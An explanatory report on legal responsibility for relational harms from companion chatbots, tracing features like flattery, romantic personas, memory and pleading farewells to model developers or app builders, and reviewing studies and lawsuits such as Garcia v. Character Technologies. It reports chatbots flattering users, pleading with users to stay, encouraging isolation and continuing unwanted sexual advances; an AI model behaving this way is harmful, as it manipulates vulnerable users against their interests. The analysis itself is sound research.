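# Allocating responsibility for relational harms between AI model developers and app builders

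## Who builds a chatbot, and what relational harm means

A chatbot is a program that replies to what a person types or says. Chatbots have existed since the 1960s, but today's run on large language models, which learn from large amounts of text and can keep up a long, open-ended conversation on almost any subject. General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude answer questions and help with work. Companion chatbots such as Character.AI and Replika are designed to act as a friend, romantic partner or confidant. People turn to both kinds for company. About half of American adults now use chatbots, one in ten for emotional support or advice and one in 25 for companionship, according to survey figures in the Congressional Research Service briefing *AI Chatbots as Companions* (2026).

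Studies have found that some of these people feel less lonely, though most of the evidence covers short periods or comes from the companies themselves. Others grow so attached that it harms them, and several families have sued after a death. Often one firm trained the model and another built the app around it. A court, a legislator or the person drafting the contract between the firms then has to decide who is responsible for the harm.

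### Relational harm

Relational harm is injury that arises from a person's emotional relationship with a chatbot. It can take the form of dependence, isolation from other people, manipulation or self-harm. If someone tells a chatbot about a painful divorce, the suffering the divorce caused is not relational harm, because it did not come from the chatbot. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) made the same distinction in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, which examined conversations donated by Character.AI and Replika users. They counted distress as relational harm only if the chatbot's replies had provoked or worsened it, if it came from an event inside the relationship, or if it resulted from relying on the chatbot.

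They also distinguished harm from reliance. Of 114 conversations, 63.2% contained at least one behaviour that the researchers link to emotional overreliance, such as confiding private troubles or letting the chatbot settle an emotional question. Only 12 conversations, or 10.5%, contained harm. Five conversations contained about 61% of all the messages that showed reliance. Neither percentage is a rate for the public, because adult volunteers supplied the chats and a transcript shows only what the user typed. It would miss, for example, that a user had stopped seeing friends if the user never mentioned it.

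One woman in the study treated a chatbot named Alaric as her romantic partner and credited it with helping to keep her alive. She also felt guilty for not making enough time for it, and was hurt that it had stopped sending her messages, gifts and poems. Alaric had encouraged her to see a doctor if her health got worse. A filter for dangerous content would flag little in this account. Dependence of this sort builds up over many ordinary messages, so tests that score one reply at a time tend to miss it.

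Relational harm can also occur without dependence. Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025), in *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, found 800 app-store reviews in which users of Replika complained of unwanted sexual advances from the chatbot. Many had wanted a platonic or therapeutic companion. In 85 of the reviews, users described failed safety measures, such as a chatbot that continued after being told to stop. These users had accepted the chatbot as a confidant, and its behaviour in that role hurt them.

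A chatbot can cause harm through bad advice, defamation or data misuse without any relationship with the user. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive. The same schedule could have hurt a stranger who read it once, so on those facts the claim is about advice. A rough test is whether the injury would have happened without the emotional bond. The test is harder to apply when the user follows the advice because of the bond. Another woman in the study by Nguyen and colleagues confided in a chatbot about her boyfriend, suggested dating the chatbot instead, and gave considerable weight to its guidance about the relationship. If that guidance had led her into serious trouble, the harm would have been both relational and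 a result of bad advice.

Defamation is a false statement that damages someone's reputation, and the victim may never have used the app. A radio host sued OpenAI over false output about him and lost, in part because the company had told users that its output is sometimes wrong, according to the ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*. Data misuse concerns what a firm does with users' intimate conversations, whether it leaks, sells or trains on them. Plaintiffs do mix these claims. Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that brings cases against chatbot makers, announced three suits against OpenAI in October in which the plaintiffs allege invasion of privacy alongside negligence and product liability.

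### The layers of a chatbot product

The user sees a single conversation. Several distinct pieces of engineering produce it, and different firms may have done each.

The model developer, the firm that trains the general-purpose language model, starts with pretraining, which runs enormous quantities of text through the model until it predicts the next word well. A pretrained model can continue a love letter or a tax form, but it has no settled manner. Post-training then shapes its manner and behaviour. In a common method, people rate the model's replies, and further training rewards the kind they prefer. Warmth and patience come largely from post-training, and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with and flatter the user too much, may also come from it.

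Someone then has to host the model, which means running it on servers. A developer that hosts its own model usually sells access through an API, a paid connection through which another firm sends text to the model and gets replies. Namvarpour and colleagues used an API to find harassment complaints among 35,105 negative reviews. They sent each review to an OpenAI model with a fixed instruction and got back a 1 or a 0. A companion app that rents its model sends users' messages in much the same way. Because all the text passes through the host's servers, the host can log it, filter it or cut the customer off.

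Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, such as several thousand affectionate dialogues. It changes the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its replies, so its effects persist across conversations. The Congressional Research Service and many engineers use the term for what this report calls post-training, so a contract clause about "fine-tuning" could refer to either firm's work unless the drafter specifies which.

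The system prompt is cheaper and quicker to change. It is a set of standing instructions, in ordinary language, that the app builder (the firm that turns a model into a product for users) sends to the model along with the user's messages. It can include a persona, with a name, a temperament, a backstory and rules about what to talk about. On Character.AI, users also write personas, specifying a character's name, personality and behavioural guidelines, and other users can then talk to it (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025, *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*). So a user may become attached to a character that another member of the public wrote. Two people in the donated conversations discussed their troubles with a Character.AI-style persona named "Psychologist".

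A language model ordinarily retains nothing from one message to the next. The app adds memory by storing earlier conversations and putting the relevant parts back into the text it sends to the model. This lets a chatbot ask on Thursday about a job interview the user mentioned on Monday. Both general-purpose chatbots and companion apps have this feature.

The user interface includes the chat window, the voice, the character's picture, the payment screen and lock-screen notifications. Its design can lengthen a session or help to end it. Replika sells subscriptions that let users customise the relationship status. By contrast, Character.AI notifies adolescents who have spent more than an hour on the platform. Age checks determine who can use the app and which version they see. They range from asking for a date of birth to requiring proof of identity. Character.AI told the ABA Journal that it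 had launched a separate version of its model for users under 18 that limits sensitive or suggestive content, but this version protects only the minors whom the age check identifies.

Dependence-inducing design is any product choice, at any of these layers, that makes a user more attached to a chatbot or less able to stop using it. The responsible layer is often hard to identify from the conversation. When a chatbot discourages a user from leaving after they say goodbye, as researchers have observed in experiments, the cause could be the ratings used in post-training or a line in the system prompt.

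### Four ways to supply a chatbot

An integrated firm both trains the model and runs the app, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. OpenAI is the defendant in the largest group of American cases. A San Francisco court coordinated twelve of them in February 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. OpenAI can dispute these allegations, but it cannot say that another firm trained the model or built the app.

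A spun-out firm with ties to a larger one is harder to classify. Former Google engineers founded Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, and Google invested heavily in it. Character Technologies trained its own model and ran its own app, so it operated much like an integrated firm. It is unclear whether Google shares responsibility through its money, people or technology. A Google spokesman told the ABA Journal that Google "has never had a role in designing or managing" the model. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that Character.AI went bankrupt, which makes the question more pressing.

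Many app builders, which statutes often call deployers or operators, rent a model through an API. The developer does the pretraining and post-training and usually the hosting. The app builder writes the system prompt, adds memory, designs the interface and checks users' ages. Either firm may take part in fine-tuning, because some developers sell it as a service on their own machines. The developer knows how it trained the model and what its tests showed, while the app builder knows who the users are and how long they stay.

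The app builder can instead use an open-weight model, whose trained parameters the developer has published for others to run and alter. Nguyen and colleagues analysed their donated chats with such models (Gemma, Kimi and GLM) because they could run them locally, without sending sensitive conversations to an outside company. When a companion app runs its own copy of such a model, the developer likewise cannot see what the app is doing or switch the model off. The app builder can also train away some of the caution that the developer put in.

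### The legal terms

A tort is an act or omission that causes an injury for which the law provides a remedy, usually money. In the United States, tort law is mostly state law, and judges developed much of it case by case, as the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) explains. Two states can therefore treat the same app differently.

Negligence is liability for failing to take reasonable care. The injured person, the plaintiff, ordinarily has to prove that the defendant owed them a legal duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused an injury of a kind the law recognises. A driver owes this duty to pedestrians, but it is much less obvious whether a model developer owes it to the users of somebody else's app. Even firms that build both the model and the app dispute that they owe a duty to victims who were not users. OpenAI has asked a Florida federal court to dismiss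 a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

Strict product liability makes a seller liable for a defective product without proof of carelessness. The plaintiff has to show that a commercial seller sold the product, that it was defective at the time, and that the defect caused the injury. One justification is that a business can bear the loss, or insure against it, more easily than the customer can. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, scholars and lawyers, set out three kinds of defect in its 1998 restatement of the law. In a manufacturing defect, one item departs from its own specifications. In a design defect, the design makes every item unreasonably dangerous. The third kind, failure to warn, means the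 product lacks adequate instructions or warnings about its risks. Manufacturing defects fit chatbots poorly because a firm serves copies of the same model to everyone, so most of the argument is about design and warnings. CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a law-school casebook, describes the controversy that followed the restatement, partly over an apparent requirement that the plaintiff point to a safer design the maker could reasonably have used.

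*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a law-journal article, describes how families of people who died after long conversations with ChatGPT have pleaded strict liability, negligence and wrongful death together. Wrongful death is a claim that relatives bring for a death caused by a tort. Pleading both negligence and strict liability is a sensible hedge for a plaintiff, because judges may decide that a chatbot is a service and that strict product liability does not apply.

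Defendants usually respond with a motion to dismiss, a request to end the case at the outset because the plaintiff would have no valid claim even if every fact in the complaint were true. The judge assumes those facts are true and hears no witnesses, so a plaintiff who survives the motion has shown that the claim is legally possible but has not yet proved anything about what the chatbot did.

Most chatbot rulings so far are of this early kind, and some settle even less. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a suit over a man who killed his mother and himself, allegedly under ChatGPT's influence. The ruling depended on whether parallel state cases would resolve every claim (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). A Los Angeles jury found against Meta and YouTube in March 2026 over allegedly addictive design (Harrison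 Dupré, *Bells Tolling*, 2026), but that was a social media case.

The ChatGPT suits also don't address how to divide responsibility, because OpenAI is both the model developer and the app builder. The best-known suit against two companies, Megan Garcia's case against Character Technologies and Google after her son's death, survived a motion to dismiss in 2025 and ended in a settlement agreement in January 2026, before any jury heard it, as JURIST reported in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). When one firm's model and another firm's app together produce a relational harm, should the model developer be responsible, the app builder, or both?

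## Tracing a harmful feature to the firm that controls it

When two firms have built a chatbot, a court has to start by finding out which features made the user dependent and which firm could have left them out, because it cannot sensibly divide responsibility for the product as a whole. These are questions of fact worth settling before anyone argues about negligence or defects. The hypothetical app below shows how a court could do this.

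### The example app

Developer M trains a general-purpose language model and rents it to other firms through an API, charging by the amount of text processed. Builder B runs a companion app on the model and told M this when it signed up. B does not fine-tune the model. Its system prompt gives the chatbot a romantic persona and instructs it to plead with users who say goodbye. B stores every conversation, and the app's memory draws on all of a user's past conversations. Users pay B a monthly subscription.

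A 19-year-old subscribes to a chatbot app. Over eight months, their sessions grow from a few minutes to several hours a night. The chatbot declares its love, agrees that the user's friends don't understand, and pleads with the user to stay at almost every goodbye. The user stops seeing those friends, drops out of university and is hospitalized after self-harm.

Both firms had some warning. Before release, M's testers noticed that the model grew more affectionate as conversations went on, but M did not tell its customers. B had compared two versions of its app and found that the pleading message kept people online longer, but it did not check how else the message affected them.

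### Four questions about each feature

The procedure starts with a list of the features that the user's side blames. Each entry should describe something a person can look for in a log, such as "the chatbot asked the user to stay after most goodbyes". An expert can trace that to a firm, but not a general complaint like "the app was addictive". The next step is to ask, for each entry, who set the feature, who could change it, who knew its effects and who profited from it.

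Documents sometimes show which firm set a feature. B probably has old versions of its system prompt, and M's post-training leaves records such as the instructions given to the people who rated replies. But much of a model's manner appears in neither, because nobody at M told the model in writing to declare love, for example. An expert then has to send the same messages to M's model with and without B's prompt, and try B's prompt on another developer's model. Behaviour that persists without the prompt comes from M's training.

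A firm can often change the effect of a feature that another firm set. B cannot retrain M's model, but it can filter the replies, rent a different model, or instruct the model not to claim feelings. M cannot edit B's prompt, but it can train the model to refuse certain instructions. Because M hosts the model, it can also end B's access.

To find out what each firm knew, the user's lawyers can ask for M's test results and for B's records of session lengths, complaints and cancellations.

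The app builder, B, collects the same subscription from someone who chats for ten minutes a day as from someone who chats for five hours. But B pays the model developer, M, for every message, so the second person costs B more and earns M more. B still gains from attached users because they are less likely to cancel. Profit does not prove that a firm controls a feature, but it may explain why the firm kept the feature after somebody noticed its effects.

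### Features that start in the model

Flattery usually begins in post-training, because people tend to give high ratings to replies that agree with them. A user who gets praise from a chatbot and arguments from friends has a reason to prefer the chatbot.

OpenAI accidentally made ChatGPT more sycophantic on 25 April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, the app's underlying model at the time. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy*. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, alongside changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check", according to a company statement quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*.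 OpenAI soon withdrew the update, as The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported that month.

OpenAI set this feature, and only OpenAI could retrain the model. Some of its testers had said the model seemed slightly "off", but users in trial groups liked it and the company went ahead, according to a DeepLearning.AI article, *The User Is Always… a Genius!*. The company had also been studying emotional dependence. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), by OpenAI researchers, describes a trial with preregistered questions, including whether a more engaging voice would change how dependent users became. The results came out a month before the update.

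The update was a model-layer failure because the fault was in how training used the ratings, even though they came from buttons in the app. An app builder renting such a model would get the flattery without asking for it and could at most soften it with a prompt. The episode shows how training can produce flattery, but it is not evidence that anyone became dependent in those few days.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that a chatbot's manner can cause attachment. The researchers adjusted the internal activity of an open-weight model, Llama-3.1-70B, to produce five versions that ranged from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. The warm versions joked, expressed emotions and claimed experiences of their own. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British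 adults to talk with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. On 100-point scales, people with warm versions felt about 10 points better understood than people with cold ones, and reported about 6 points more sadness when conversations ended. In a separate group of 1,506 people who had only one conversation, the model's warmth had no detectable effect on how much they wanted AI companionship a month later.

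Over the four weeks, people's sadness at parting from the chatbot kept rising, even as the warm versions' lead over the cold ones in engagement shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 by the twentieth. Kirk and colleagues counted participants as showing signs of dependency if they wanted the chatbot more while liking it less, and 23% of the sample did. For every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, one additional person showed this pattern. The result also helps explain why chatbots flatter users. Developers typically collect ratings after a single interaction, when warmth is most appealing, so the ratings overstate how much people will like it later.

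The trial is limited as evidence against any particular firm. It compared warm models with deliberately cold ones, so the effect relative to an ordinary model would probably be smaller. Attachment peaked at moderate warmth and fell again for the warmest version, so the most effusive persona is not necessarily the most dangerous. Warmth neither improved nor damaged participants' emotional and social health. The researchers altered the model itself, but an app builder could ask for much the same behaviour in a prompt, so warmth can build attachment whichever firm supplies it.

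Benchmarks are more useful for separating the firms' contributions because they send the same messages to different models. *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) sent 368 messages, based on Reddit posts about AI companionship, to four general-purpose models in their standard form, with no companion persona. All four encouraged companionship more often than they set limits, Google's Gemma-3 the most and Microsoft's Phi-4 the least. When users expressed romantic feelings, Phi-4 replied that it was not a person and had no feelings. When asked to accept a name, Gemma-3 replied that the idea was lovely and made the conversations more personal. The model a builder rents therefore already has some tendency to act as a companion before the builder writes a prompt.

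Romantic attachment grows over many messages. *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models from four developers in conversations of up to 12 exchanges, with another AI model playing four invented users aged 22 to 58. In some conversations, the user began with warm thanks, then spoke of a genuine connection, and finally treated the chatbot as one of the most important relationships in their life. The researchers ran 800 conversations and scored each reply from 0, for keeping a boundary, to 3, for actively encouraging the attachment. Averages ranged from 0.14 for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.99 for one of xAI's Grok models. Another Grok model told a user, "Yes, come to me first". Models from the same developer scored alike regardless of size, with Google's two at 0.80 and 0.82 and OpenAI's at 0.39 and 0.40.

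Singh and colleagues take this as a sign that post-training shapes the behaviour. Their design cannot rule out differences in the pretraining data, but the developer does both pretraining and post-training, so the distinction hardly matters for tracing. The size of the gap between models is less certain. A Claude model played the users and gave the main scores, and the Claude models came out best. A second scorer, from OpenAI, ranked the eight models in almost the same order, but its highest score was 2.4 times its lowest, instead of seven times. Scores also depend on what the user says. In the test by Kaffee and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 was the most likely to turn down a human role when users talked about intimacy, but among the least likely to set limits when users disclosed distress. A benchmark could show that M's model returned affection more readily than its competitors, but not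 how much of the user's injury followed from that.

### Features that start in the app

A persona gives users a specific character to become attached to. In *AISPA* (2026), an audit of system prompts from real products, an expert panel found that several prompts appeared to encourage attachment and discourage users from leaving. One called the chatbot a "friend" and "good listener". Because the app builder writes these prompts, the persona is the easiest feature to trace.

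Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy*, tested the effect of changing a chatbot's persona while keeping the model the same. They randomly gave 9,586 new users of Agnes AI, a Singapore-based chatbot, either a warm, empathetic persona or a brief, neutral one for 18 days. Users with the warm persona exchanged 24.2% more rounds of messages. The warm persona increased the number of later sessions by 49.4% among people whose opening message was social and by 12.2% among people who had come with a task. Its effect on the number of sessions grew over time. So B's persona could have increased the user's time in the app without any change to M's model. But Li and colleagues measured how much people used the app, not whether they became dependent on it.

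OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab tried to measure dependence directly in a 28-day trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. People who spent longer with the chatbot each day ended the trial lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and socialised less with other people. However, participants chose how long to talk, so lonely people may have talked more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot.

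The features the researchers assigned at random gave less expected results. They set the manner of the two voices with system prompts, so the comparison is relevant to the app layer. Among people who used the chatbot for equal amounts of time, those with the engaging voice were less dependent than those who typed, although this advantage faded with heavy use. The engaging voice also led people to use the chatbot for longer, 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text, and comparing people at equal usage leaves out any harm from that extra time. Personal topics were associated with slightly less dependence than freely chosen ones, whereas Kirk and colleagues found that emotional conversations raised reliance by almost 9 points compared with political ones. The two trials used different questionnaires and comparison groups, so they may not contradict each other. Neither trial included anyone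 like the 19-year-old, and the heaviest user in the OpenAI and MIT trial averaged under 28 minutes a day.

Surveys reach heavier users but have the same problem with cause and effect. Zhang and colleagues found that Character.AI users who came mainly for companionship reported lower wellbeing, especially if they used the app intensively and confided a lot, although heavier use in general went with higher wellbeing. People with few friends were more likely to seek companionship from the app, so their lower wellbeing may have come before they used it.

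Memory should deepen attachment because a chatbot that recalls a user's bad week seems to share a history with them. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, recommends that designers let users control what the app remembers and not use memory to create dependency. The experimental evidence that memory deepens attachment is weak, though. Kirk and colleagues gave some participants a model that could read their earlier chats, and the participants noticed, but it made little difference to their attachment. Warm models without any memory also seemed more personalised than cold ones. Four weeks of short chats may be too little for a shared history to matter, so the trial does not rule out an effect from B's memory feature, but the user's lawyers would need other evidence of one.

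The evidence is much stronger for the pleading farewell, at least as a way of keeping people online. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, a Harvard Business School working paper, tested six popular companion apps. In 200 conversations per app, an AI model posing as a user exchanged four pairs of messages with the chatbot and then said goodbye. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies tried to manipulate the user into staying. The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. On Flourish, a wellness app, it was zero. All the apps except Flourish sold premium extras, and three of them carried advertising. The results suggest that pleading is a choice, since a companion app can work without it. They do not show whether the pleading comes from the model or from the app built on it,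 because the apps may differ in their models as well as their prompts.

The same researchers then ran an experiment that did isolate the effect of the message. They had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and say goodbye, to which Jessie gave one of six prepared replies. After a polite farewell, participants sent an average of 0.23 further messages and stayed 16 seconds. A plea of the kind B uses ("I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!") raised those averages to 0.93 messages and 42 seconds. A teasing reply, in which Jessie had one more thing to say, raised them to 3.6 messages and 98 seconds. People stayed out of curiosity or to answer back in anger, and neither enjoyment nor guilt explained the extra time. Three-quarters of those who kept writing said again that they wanted to leave.

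This is good evidence that B's message works against what users want in the moment. But it comes from people who were new to the chatbot and were delayed by a minute or two, and guilt might well matter more after eight months. A goodbye is also a convenient trigger. De Freitas and colleagues found that in real conversations on other chatbots, people were more likely to say goodbye the more messages they had exchanged, so a pleading message mostly reaches the users who are already most engaged.

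Streaks and paid intimacy are also the builder's features, though B's app has neither. A streak counts the consecutive days someone has used the app and resets when they miss one, so a day off feels like a loss. Paid intimacy puts affection or a romantic status behind a subscription. It ties the firm's income to the strength of the attachment, and a user who has paid for a relationship may find it harder to give up. None of the four experiments by Kirk, Li, Fang, De Freitas and their colleagues tested either feature. The developer has no part in a streak counter, but it does have a part in paid intimacy because the builder can only sell affectionate replies if the model will write them.

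### Features that both firms shape

Builders and developers both shape most of what a companion chatbot writes. The builder asks for a behaviour, and the developer's training determines how readily the model complies. HumaneBench, a test created by Building Humane Technology, measures this by running the same 800 scenarios under different system prompts. ForkLog reported that 67% of the 15 models tested began to behave harmfully when a simple prompt told them to disregard the user's wellbeing. Only GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 continued to behave well. HumaneBench's *Can AI Be Humane?*, a summary covering 14 models, reports that every model improved when the prompt asked for humane behaviour, by an average of 17%. So a builder can make most models behave better or worse, and some developers have made their models harder to turn harmful.

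Comparing finished apps cannot divide the credit or blame in this way. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) compared how GPT-4.1, Character.AI and Replika respond to vulnerable users. GPT-4.1 tended to give advice and ask questions, Replika mostly asked follow-up questions, and Character.AI had no dominant approach. The paper links these differences to persona design, which is plausible, but the products did not share one model, so differences between models could also have contributed.

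For the same reason, it is hard to tell which firm is responsible when a companion claims to need its user. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), users told interviewers that their companions claimed to need them and described the relationship as irreplaceable. One woman's parents had not supported her going to a concert, and her companion suggested they might not understand how precious the concert was to her. That line could have come from the persona or from a model that had learned to take the user's side.

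### Filling in the table

An expert can replay the example app's conversations. Suppose the expert takes 100 of the user's goodbyes from B's logs and sends each to M's model along with the messages that led up to it. The model pleads in 80 replies with B's full prompt, and in 5 when the expert deletes the instruction to plead. Another developer's model pleads in 30 with B's full prompt. B's instruction accounts for nearly all the pleading, so B set that feature. M's model also followed the instruction far more often than the other developer's model did, so M could have reduced the pleading too.

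M's model produces declarations of love in 90 replies with the persona and in 35 without it, so the behaviour began in training and the persona increased it. The expert should start some of these replays from the first day of the relationship, because later conversations already contain declarations of love and a model tends to continue in the style of the text it receives.

| Feature | Who set it | Who could change it | Evidence that it builds attachment |
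|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery and agreement | M, in post-training | M by retraining; B partly, by prompt | The GPT-4o update shows how training produces it. Its effect on dependence is less clear. |
| Claims of love and feeling | M, increased by B's persona | Both | Kirk and colleagues: warm models raised sadness at parting by 6 points in a randomised trial. |
| Staying in a romantic role | M in training; B asked for the role | Both | Singh and colleagues: developers' models differ widely in how far they return affection. The test used simulated users. |
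| Romantic persona | B | B; M by training the model to refuse it or by cutting B off | Li and colleagues: a warm persona increased use. They did not measure dependence. |
| Lasting memory | B | B | Weak. Kirk and colleagues found little effect on attachment over four weeks. |
| Pleading farewell | B | B; M partly, by training the model to refuse | De Freitas and colleagues: a plea kept people online longer after one short chat. |

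The replay only works with the version of the model that the user talked to. Developers replace their models often, and if M has deleted that version, the expert can test only its successor, which may be warmer or colder. As soon as a claim looks likely, the user's lawyers should ask M to keep that version and B to keep its prompts and logs.

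## Deciding whether product liability applies to a chatbot

Suppose the expert has traced the pleading farewells to B and much of the affection to M. The user's lawyers must then choose a legal theory, which affects what they have to prove about each firm. Strict liability covers products and their parts. If B's app is a product, the lawyers need not show that B was careless, and M may be liable as the supplier of a defective part. If the app is a service, the main claim is negligence, and the lawyers must establish that each firm owed the user a duty of care. M will argue that it owed none because it never dealt with the user.

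Courts have usually treated software as a service, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*. The best-known chatbot ruling treated the software as a product, but only for some claims.

### The *Garcia* ruling

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google after the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III. Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida summarised Garcia's allegations in a May 2025 order, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Sewell was 14 when he downloaded Character.AI in April 2023, when the app was rated for ages 12 and over. He talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, one of which told him it loved him and asked him to stay faithful to it. The complaint alleges that he was addicted within a couple of months. He spent more time alone in his bedroom, quit a school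 basketball team and began paying $9.99 a month for the premium version. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder and blamed social media. His parents confiscated his phone in February 2024. Five days later he found it, exchanged a few last messages with the character and died by suicide.

Garcia also alleged that the technology came from Google, where Character.AI's founders had worked on a conversational model called LaMDA. Google declined to release LaMDA in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies, and the founders left that November. Google later supplied Character.AI's computing power. In August 2024 it agreed to a $2.7 billion deal for a licence to the startup's model and rehired the founders. Conway let the claims against Google go forward too, partly on the theory that the company had supplied a component of the app.

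The defendants argued that the app was a service. Florida follows the older restatement, which does not define a product and gives only physical examples, such as a car, a water heater and a chair. Judges elsewhere had refused to treat ideas and words as products, for example in a suit that blamed a video game for a stabbing. But in 2022 a Florida trial court called Lyft's app a product in a suit by someone a Lyft driver had hit. The plaintiff alleged that the app had distracted the driver, so the complaint concerned how the app worked, not any idea expressed in it. Conway drew the same distinction, holding that Character.AI was a product "so far as Plaintiff's claims arise from defects in the Character A.I. app", as opposed to ideas or expressions within it.

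She counted four things as design: the lack of age checks, the lack of a way to report problems, users' inability to exclude indecent content, and the characters' human mannerisms, such as stuttering. The sexual conversations were content, but she reasoned that they had been possible only because of the design defects. That reasoning is generous to plaintiffs, because almost anything a chatbot writes is possible only because of some design choice, and the stuttering she counted as design is itself content. Even with the app treated as a product, Garcia would still have had to prove that it was defective. In *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015), the Florida Supreme Court kept a test based on whether a product is more dangerous than consumers would expect. It declined to replace that test with the risk-utility test, which weighs a design's dangers against the burden of avoiding them.

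Garcia's negligence claim also survived. Conway found a duty under Florida law because the defendants had released something that created a foreseeable risk and were in a position to control it. She found no support for the separate argument that the company had taken control of Sewell as a hospital does of a patient. A court applying her foreseeable-risk reasoning to M would look at what M's testers had noticed about growing affection and whether M could have retrained the model or ended B's access.

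The defendants also argued that the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict speech, including through damages, barred every claim because users have a right to receive what the chatbot writes. Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' rights, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. The defendants had compared their chatbot to characters in video games, which the Supreme Court treats as protected speech, without explaining how they were alike. She also cited a separate opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had asked whether any human makes an expressive choice when a company leaves a decision to a language model.

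In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on the Technology & Marketing Law Blog, law professor Eric Goldman called this plainly wrong. He argued that words strung together are speech and that the judge should have asked who the speaker was. He is probably right, but plaintiffs can sometimes recover for harmful speech. In July 2026, a Delaware judge allowed activist Robby Starbuck to proceed with a defamation suit over false statements by Google's Bard chatbot (Claims Journal, 2026). *Garcia* settled with no admission of liability (Fortune, 2026), so no appeals court will review Conway's rulings.

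### Separating design from content

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California had already drawn a similar line in *In re Social Media Adolescent Addiction* (2023), in which the plaintiffs accuse Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube of addicting children. Both sides wanted a single answer for each platform, but she considered the alleged defects one at a time. Section 230 is a statute that protects online services from liability for what other people post, so she asked whether the company could fix each defect without changing how it published users' posts. It could add age checks, parental controls, optional time limits and an easier way to delete an account. It could not end the endless feed or impose time limits by default without publishing less. The plaintiffs could sue over notifications about a company's own awards,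 but not over notifications about other users' posts.

A month earlier, Judge Carolyn Kuhl of the Los Angeles County Superior Court (2023) had ruled that the same platforms were not products. She still allowed a negligence claim because the plaintiffs had adequately alleged that design features caused their harm. So a plaintiff can still have a negligence claim even if the court decides that a platform is not a product.

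A First Amendment defence is more dangerous because it can defeat product liability and negligence claims together. In *Angelilli v. Activision*, a family sued over a boy who began playing video games at six and allegedly became addicted. In April 2025 federal judge April Perry in Chicago dismissed both kinds of claim against Roblox. The Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Section 230 and the First Amendment Curtail An Online Videogame Addiction Lawsuit* quotes much of the ruling. Perry held that Section 230 covered the games and social contact that other users supplied, and that the First Amendment covered the characters and costumes that Roblox made. The family argued that they objected to the company's conduct, not its content. Perry compared this to arguing that a ban on ending chapters with cliffhangers would leave a book's content alone because it only moves the chapter headings. The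 same blog's *Google and Roblox Defeat Videogame Addiction Lawsuit* describes *Courtright v. Epic Games*, in which another judge also ruled for game developers and distinguished the social media litigation.

Goldman thinks Perry was right and Conway wrong. He argues that product liability is for physical goods and that an app's design is part of what its maker expresses. He calls the line between defects in an app and ideas in it "illusory", because nobody can describe the defect without describing what the app does. He adds that a missing age check cannot be a defect, since the First Amendment forbids the government from requiring one. That last point has weakened since he wrote, because in June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on websites with sexual content, although companion apps are a different case.

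The best reply to the rest of his objection is to ask what the firm would have to change to make its product safer. In *Lemmon v. Snap*, parents whose children died in a car travelling at over 100 miles per hour sued over a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, let them proceed because Snap could have made the filter safer without altering anything its users posted. But a chatbot consists mostly of messages that the firm's own model writes, so this test works well for some of its features and badly for others.

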